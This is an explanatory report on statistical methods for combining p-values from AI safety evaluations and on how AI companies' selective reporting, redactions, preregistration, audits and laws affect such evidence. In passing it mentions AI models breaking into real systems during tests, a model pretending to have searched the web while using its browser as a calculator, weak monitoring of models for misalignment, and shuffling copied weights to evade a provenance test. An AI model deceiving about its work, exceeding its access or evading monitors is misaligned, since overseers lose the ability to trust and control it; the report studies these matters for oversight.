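One alternative is the harmonic mean p-value, which Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, proposed for tests whose dependence is unknown. With equal weights, it is the number of tests divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their p-values. For the three reported results it is

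3 / (1000 + 100 + 50) = 0.0026.

The smallest p-value has the most influence on the harmonic mean because its reciprocal is the largest. When the harmonic mean is small, a reader can treat it as an approximate p-value. For more accuracy, Wilson lowers the 5 per cent cut-off to 0.040 for ten tests and 0.036 for a hundred.

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, use the harmonic mean of p-values to compare language models across datasets. Their example compares 15 models on code-completion tasks in four programming languages. They first merge three scores within each language, then test each pair of models, and combine p-values only across languages, where the tasks differ. They advise combining the data directly as far as possible, because that preserves the most information. They avoid Stouffer's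 method partly because it is sensitive to p-values near 1.

The method also appeals to researchers whose tests are nominally independent. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses*, which describes the methods of an international survey, combines p-values from different countries this way. Each country has its own respondents, but all of them share questions, translation procedures and data-cleaning techniques. AI evaluations that use separate prompts but a common grader are similar.

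The harmonic mean p-value is robust to some dependence between tests, but not all. Wilson, Wang and Rustamov (2020), in *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests*, cite a simulation by other statisticians in which a test at the 5 per cent level falsely rejected 9 per cent of the time. For 1,000 tests at the 1 per cent level, they put the highest possible false rejection rate at 6.2 times the nominal level. A stricter cut-off protects against every form of dependence, but in their simulations it usually had less power than the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests.

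For a handful of evaluations, few methods do much better than Bonferroni. It is valid under any dependence, because the probability that at least one of k null p-values is at or below t is at most kt. On the three reported results it gives 0.003, barely larger than the harmonic mean's 0.0026. It does poorly on collections of middling results. For example, clean runs of 100 prompts tested against a 1 per cent limit would always give a combined p-value of 1.

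### Imperfect judges

Many evaluations use a language model as the grader. If the grader makes mistakes, correcting for correlation is not enough, because the individual p-values are wrong. Suppose a grader misses one failure in five and never marks a good answer as a failure. A model that fails on exactly 5 per cent of prompts will appear to fail on 4 per cent. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 5 per cent, a safety test will falsely conclude that the model's failure rate is below the limit about 41 per cent of the time. Combining three such evaluations by Stouffer's method raises this to 83 per cent, and with ten the false conclusion is almost certain.

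Feng and colleagues correct for this by having people label a small sample of answers that the judge has also graded. From this sample the evaluator estimates the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers it wrongly marks as failures. A model exactly at the limit r will then have an apparent failure rate of

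r′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r,

so the evaluator tests the judge's figures against r′ instead of r. The estimates of TPR and FPR are themselves uncertain, so the test adds their variances to the sampling variance and requires a lower apparent failure rate before it rejects.

Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, the judge grades 10,000 answers, and people label another 500, of which 15 are failures. If the judge's estimated TPR is 90 per cent and its estimated FPR is 1 per cent, r′ is 5.45 per cent. Allowing for uncertainty, the test rejects only if the judge's measured rate is below about 4.4 per cent, which corresponds to a true rate of about 3.9 per cent. With the 500 human labels alone, the measured rate would have to be below about 3.4 per cent. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true rate of about 4.6 per cent would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss from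 estimating the error rates the "oracle gap".

Using a poor judge is worse than using human labels alone, and Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps in large samples. If the limit on the failure rate is 5 per cent and the judge catches 90 per cent of failures, its false positive rate must be below about 3.4 per cent when the model's true failure rate is close to 5 per cent, and below about 1.7 per cent when the true rate is 3 per cent. Safer models therefore need more accurate judges. In their experiments, a family of methods called prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's grades without modelling its errors, usually had more power than their own test, but their test also shows how good the judge is.

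Their test is weakest when failures are rare, because it relies on normal approximations. If a model fails on 1 per cent of prompts, a sample of 500 human labels will contain about five failures, too few to estimate the TPR well. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people often disagree about what counts as a safety failure.

Combining corrected results brings back the problem of correlation. In the example above, uncertainty about the judge accounts for 87 per cent of the total variance. If several evaluations of this size rely on the same 500 human labels, their z-scores will have a correlation of about 0.87, and Stouffer's method applied to three of them will falsely reject 16 per cent of the time. The variance correction makes the test valid again, but even with an unlimited number of evaluations with the same z-score, the combined z-score would be only about 7 per cent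 higher than that of a single evaluation. Adding human labels would help much more than adding evaluations.

### Modelling the results directly

An evaluator who has the result for every prompt can fit one statistical model to all the results instead of combining p-values. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend this approach in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST, the US standards institute, published as AI 800-3 in February 2026.

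A single score can stand for two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. The same distinction applies to failure rates. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, one run gives its exact failure rate on the test prompts. A p-value is then useful only for a claim about prompts outside the test, which is usually the claim that matters for safety.

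Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. These give each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. The mixed models therefore account for dependence from shared questions without a separate correction. The researchers applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, shows that the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower confidence intervals. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

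A mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks from one benchmark, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are valid. NIST reports that the models answered each question more consistently on the table task. But the questions in that task varied more in difficulty. Running each question ten times would therefore help less on the table task, because repetition averages out inconsistency but adds no new questions.

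A mixed model requires more assumptions, though an evaluator can check some of them against the data. In a clean run, meaning one with no failures, the model can't estimate how much failure rates vary between prompts unless the analyst supplies that information from elsewhere. For a clean run on independent prompts, (1 − r)ⁿ is still the better tool.

### A case where independence is proved

Fisher's method does work well in one area of AI testing. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models were trained separately or one derives from the other. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights.

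The language models they study are stacks of blocks, each with a layer of hidden units whose order is arbitrary. Shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change the model's output, and under standard training methods every order is equally likely. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other. The pairing is a random shuffle if the models are unrelated, but units tend to pair with those in the same position if one model derives from the other. For each block, the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units gives a p-value.

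The units of one block can be shuffled without affecting any other block, so Zhu and colleagues can prove that the p-values from different blocks are independent under the null, as Fisher's method requires. The model's design fixes the number of blocks, 32 in their main experiment, so anyone with both sets of weights can calculate all the p-values without trusting a company to report them. Of the 210 pairs among 21 models, 69 were related, and the combined p-value was extremely small for all 69.

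In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) try to detect whether a provider has quietly replaced the model behind a service. They compare samples of the service's text on word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and combine the three p-values by Fisher's method. They call the three features "arguably independent" but do not prove it. All three come from the same texts, and they note that measures of vocabulary are sensitive to text length.

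Even the proof by Zhu and colleagues holds only if nobody has tampered with the weights. Someone who copies a model and then shuffles its hidden units can escape the test. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that resists this shuffling but has no proof of validity. They checked it on the 141 unrelated pairs instead, and its values were close to uniform.

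## What AI companies report and what they leave out

Correcting a combined p-value for selective reporting requires knowing either the reporting rule or the number of tests the company ran. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' test on model weights, most evaluations take place inside the company, and outsiders learn only what it discloses. The clearest count of hidden attempts comes from a public leaderboard.

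### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having users type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns these "battles" into a score for each language model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million battles and audited 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

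"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that the site's organisers let a few providers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models.

If 27 versions are equally good and their scores are independent, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. Testing whether the highest-scoring version beats some fixed mark at the 5 per cent level would reject a true null 75 per cent of the time. If each of the three reported results were the best of 27 attempts, the corrected p-values would be 0.027, 0.24 and 0.42. Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of 0.065, which is no longer significant.

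Versions differ in quality, so part of the top scorer's lead is usually real, and a company has good reason to try several versions and release the best. The bias comes from using the same votes to choose the version and to report its score. Scoring the chosen version on new votes would remove the bias. Singh and colleagues submitted private versions of their own and also ran simulations, and both showed that choosing the best-scoring version raises the published score.

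Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than rival models.

Uneven access to data distorts scores in a different way. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Correcting for the number of attempts would not remove this advantage, because training on Arena data raises the score of every attempt.

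Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers forbid providers to withdraw scores and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. The ban would let readers see every attempt. The limit alone would not be enough, because reporting the best of three equal versions still gives a false rejection rate of 14 per cent, and a provider testing three at a time could test dozens in a year.

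The organisers had already promised in a December 2024 policy to show models to users at consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues observed disparities after that. The leaderboard has remained influential. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, used its April 2026 rankings to help decide which companies to include.

### What surveys of safety reports count

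Companies run their internal safety tests themselves, so researchers have to rely on the reports that companies publish with their models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti checked three of these reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all dated from spring 2025. The researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available.

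At least one of the three reports met each of 16 criteria in part or in full, and none met the other seven. The best-documented evaluation in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the reports stated concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions about the model's capabilities. Readers who want to test for safety therefore have to set the test's limit themselves, after seeing the results.

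The format of a test can affect how much two models' scores differ. OpenAI's o3 report includes a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 per cent. When the test's creators later used a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. If each model had answered 300 questions independently, the p-value for the hypothesis that o3 is no better than o1 would be 0.5 on the easier version and about 0.01 on the harder one. OpenAI may not have chosen the format for its result, since the creators published their recommended method after the o3 report came out. But a company that had run both versions could have chosen which p-value to report.

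STREAM calls for the number of questions, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, which together are often enough to calculate a p-value. It also calls for a statement of whether the company registered its falsification conditions in advance. Its summary checklist does not call for a list of all the tests the company ran, so a report could meet every item without revealing how many there were.

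The AI Agent Index used public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers to examine 30 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing code. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 25 of the 30 have no published internal safety results and 23 have no published data from third-party testing. Only four have a system card (a formal safety and evaluation document) for the agent itself. Leon Staufer, who led the index's update, says that developers are much more forthcoming about what their agents can do than about their safety.

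Only 5 of the 30 developers published reports, and the right correction depends on whether the other 25 ran safety tests. If they ran none, no correction is needed. Suppose instead that all 30 ran tests and every agent was exactly at the limit. If each developer publishes its whole report or nothing, selection can make any given set of results at most six times as common among published reports as among all reports, so multiplying the combined p-value by six corrects for it. For the three reported results, Fisher's 0.000027 becomes 0.00016. If developers instead chose which individual results to publish, and published one in six, the reader would have to multiply each p-value by six before combining them, and Fisher's method would give 0.0027.

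Withholding whole reports therefore distorts the combined p-value much less than withholding individual results. The Index covers only withheld reports, so the five agents with published results could still have any number of unreported tests.

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in its Summer 2026 index, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. A panel of seven experts gave no company more than a C+ overall. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The institute says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, because the companies control what they disclose. It also has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

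### Tests not run, withheld or poorly described

Surveys of disclosure mix three kinds of gap, which affect a combined p-value differently.

A result may be missing because the company never ran the test. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on the flagship models it assessed. Skipping the trial leaves a risk unexamined, but it does not invalidate the p-values from other tests, even if the company skipped it because it expected a bad result, since it decided before there were any data to select. If that expectation came from a pilot of another test, the p-value from the full version of that test remains valid as long as it does not include the pilot's results.

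If the company ran a test and withheld the result because of what it showed, the false rejection rates calculated earlier apply. Outsiders can't tell this case from one in which the company never ran the test.

Finally, a company may publish a score without enough detail to calculate a p-value. Suppose a report gives a failure rate of 2 per cent and the limit is 5 per cent. If the evaluation used 100 prompts, the p-value is 0.12. If it used 1,000, the p-value is below one in a million. Leaving out a result because the number of prompts is missing does not bias the combined p-value, provided the omission has nothing to do with the score. But a company could describe its good results in full and its bad ones vaguely. A reader who left out the vague ones would then unknowingly select the good results, even though every score was public.

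### What METR saw

Outside evaluators have occasionally seen both what a company published and what it held back. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development. The report relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on the published evidence alone. Other evidence, including its own evaluations, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

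METR also received non-public material for other reviews. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw an unredacted version. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR its models' scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

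A reader would need a count like 212 to bound the effect of unreported tests. If the three reported results had been the smallest p-values from 212 independent tests for safety, Tippett's method would give a combined p-value of 0.19. But 212 is the number of benchmarks whose scores Anthropic shared with METR, and Anthropic may have run others.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives the most direct evidence about what a company leaves out. METR worked from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and examples missing from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR called the report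 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

In this case the withheld material was less favourable than the published material, as one would expect under selective reporting. But this is only one case, and it concerns examples rather than p-values. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and did neither.

METR published two more assessments in November, after Anthropic had begun giving it employee-like access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on this point. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's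 research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public version therefore gave the conclusion but left out the uncertainty. Similarly, a company that published only "passed" for a p-value of 0.049 would hide how close the model came to failing.

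### Saying whether a redaction matters

In its reviews, METR states whether the company redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The October review had no redactions.

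According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

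Readers learn from this practice whether the published evidence is enough to support the conclusion, which they could not work out alone. They still cannot correct a p-value, because they do not have a reporting rule or the number of tests. They rely on METR's judgement of the hidden evidence rather than on an assumption about the company's choices.

An evaluator with full access could combine the p-values from all of a company's evaluations and publish only the combined p-value. Fisher's sum over 40 tests would reveal little about any one of them, so the company could keep the prompts and individual scores confidential. If the tests were independent and the company had fixed the set in advance, the ordinary chi-squared distribution with 80 degrees of freedom would apply. Readers would not need to correct for selective reporting, but they would have to trust that the evaluator had seen every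 result.

### Reasons for withholding results

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Similarly, Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Reed and colleagues mention another concern, that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

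These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but the omissions still depend on the results. A successful attempt to get a model to design a weapon is more dangerous to publish than a failed one. A gap in a monitoring system is more useful to an attacker than a description of the part that works. A company that withholds results only to prevent misuse can therefore withhold the same results as one that hides bad news. In tests for danger, both tend to withhold small p-values, so the combined test will miss danger more often.

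The same reasons apply much less to the number of tests. A company could say that it ran 41 tests of biological capability and withheld 12 results for security reasons without describing any prompts. It could also say how many of the 12 were above the level of concern. These counts might sometimes be sensitive, for instance if they revealed a capability that nobody outside the company suspected. But security does not explain why a report omits the number of ordinary refusal tests the company ran.

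### Registering tests in advance

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study by OpenAI researchers of whether they could predict how often a new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies and used the rates as forecasts.

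The researchers registered two hypotheses on 6 March 2026. The first was that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The second was that they would be more accurate than forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts, in the nine categories where the researchers could make that comparison. After the model's release, the researchers improved their method, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They found and corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. The paper gives the one-sided p-values for every stage.

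| Stage | Better than assuming no change | Better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Without the registration and the full table, a company could have published only the 0.006. Williams and colleagues use the corrected figures, report that the first hypothesis failed, and say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmatory. Fisher's method does not apply to the two tests because they use the same forecasts. The Bonferroni method does apply, and it gives 0.094 for the final pair.

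The third hypothesis was a test for safety. It stated that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies, a limit fixed in advance. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. A kind exactly at the limit would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times with a probability of only about 0.5 per cent. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which puts the chance of missing any of them at no more than 5 per cent. The audit found none. The conclusion depends on the assumption about what the audit can find, and the evidence for that is limited because the researchers had tested the audit's sensitivity on only one earlier misbehaviour, in which a model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

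Public registration shows how many tests were run only if the company registers every test. A developer could run an automated evaluation privately, see that the model passes, and then register it as if it were new. For the OpenAI study, readers have to take the team's word that nobody looked at the outcomes before 21 April. Registration is more convincing when the data do not exist yet, as with the March forecasts.

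The same study suggests how outsiders could check a company without its data. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. The inspector's comparison requires that the company and the inspector draw prompts from the same population, which a public collection like WildChat could provide.

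### Lists and audits

If a company listed every test it ran, readers could apply the bound that Fisher's method gives when the number of tests is known. The company would first have to define what counts as one test. It may run an evaluation with several prompts, settings and versions of a model, and may also run it to find bugs in the evaluation. If it counted 30 such runs as one test, readers could not tell whether it had chosen among their results. The list should therefore include every run whose result the company could have chosen to report.

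A company can miss incidents even when it tries to count them all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The first count was too low even though Anthropic had no evident reason to hide the fourth incident after disclosing three.

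Auditors could check a company's list against its computing records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the first level as the peak of current practice and the upper two as not yet feasible. An auditor today could therefore confirm that a list matches the records the company provides, but could not guarantee that those records are complete.

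Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This objection also applies to p-values, because an auditor who knew the exact number of tests could not calculate one if a company reported only that the risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same weakness in 12 companies' published policies on managing severe risks. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. But a count of tests would be useful for the narrower claims that companies do make, such as a refusal rate on a stated set of prompts.

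### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, but these need not list every test. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. This description resembles METR's redaction statement, except that the company writes it and need not say whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

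The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a complete list of results. Companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, and to explain how they ran and scored the tests. However, the company decides which results are relevant, and the public may see only a summary. The AI Office could combine p-values from the full report, which outside readers cannot do.

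New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Readers would not learn from either how many evaluations a company ran. Illinois's SB 315 is more promising because it requires annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Those audits could reveal unreported tests if the auditors examine the records of individual evaluations as well as the company's compliance with its framework.

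### Estimating a company's reporting rule

No published study appears to have estimated a reporting rule for AI companies' own evaluations, or to have combined their p-values while correcting for selective reporting. The mathematical methods exist, but researchers lack access to the unreported results. Researchers were able to estimate the rule for antidepressant trials because the US regulator had a record of the unpublished ones. An evaluator with access to a company's internal results could do the same by checking which of them the company made public.

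The estimate of w would not have to be very precise. Suppose an evaluator found that a company had published all of its significant results in tests for safety and 10 of its 40 non-significant ones. The estimate would be 0.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.41. Across that interval, Fisher's method gives corrected combined p-values from 0.0025 to 0.0002 for the three reported results. The evidence would be strong at either end, and the company would not have to publish any of the 30 missing results.
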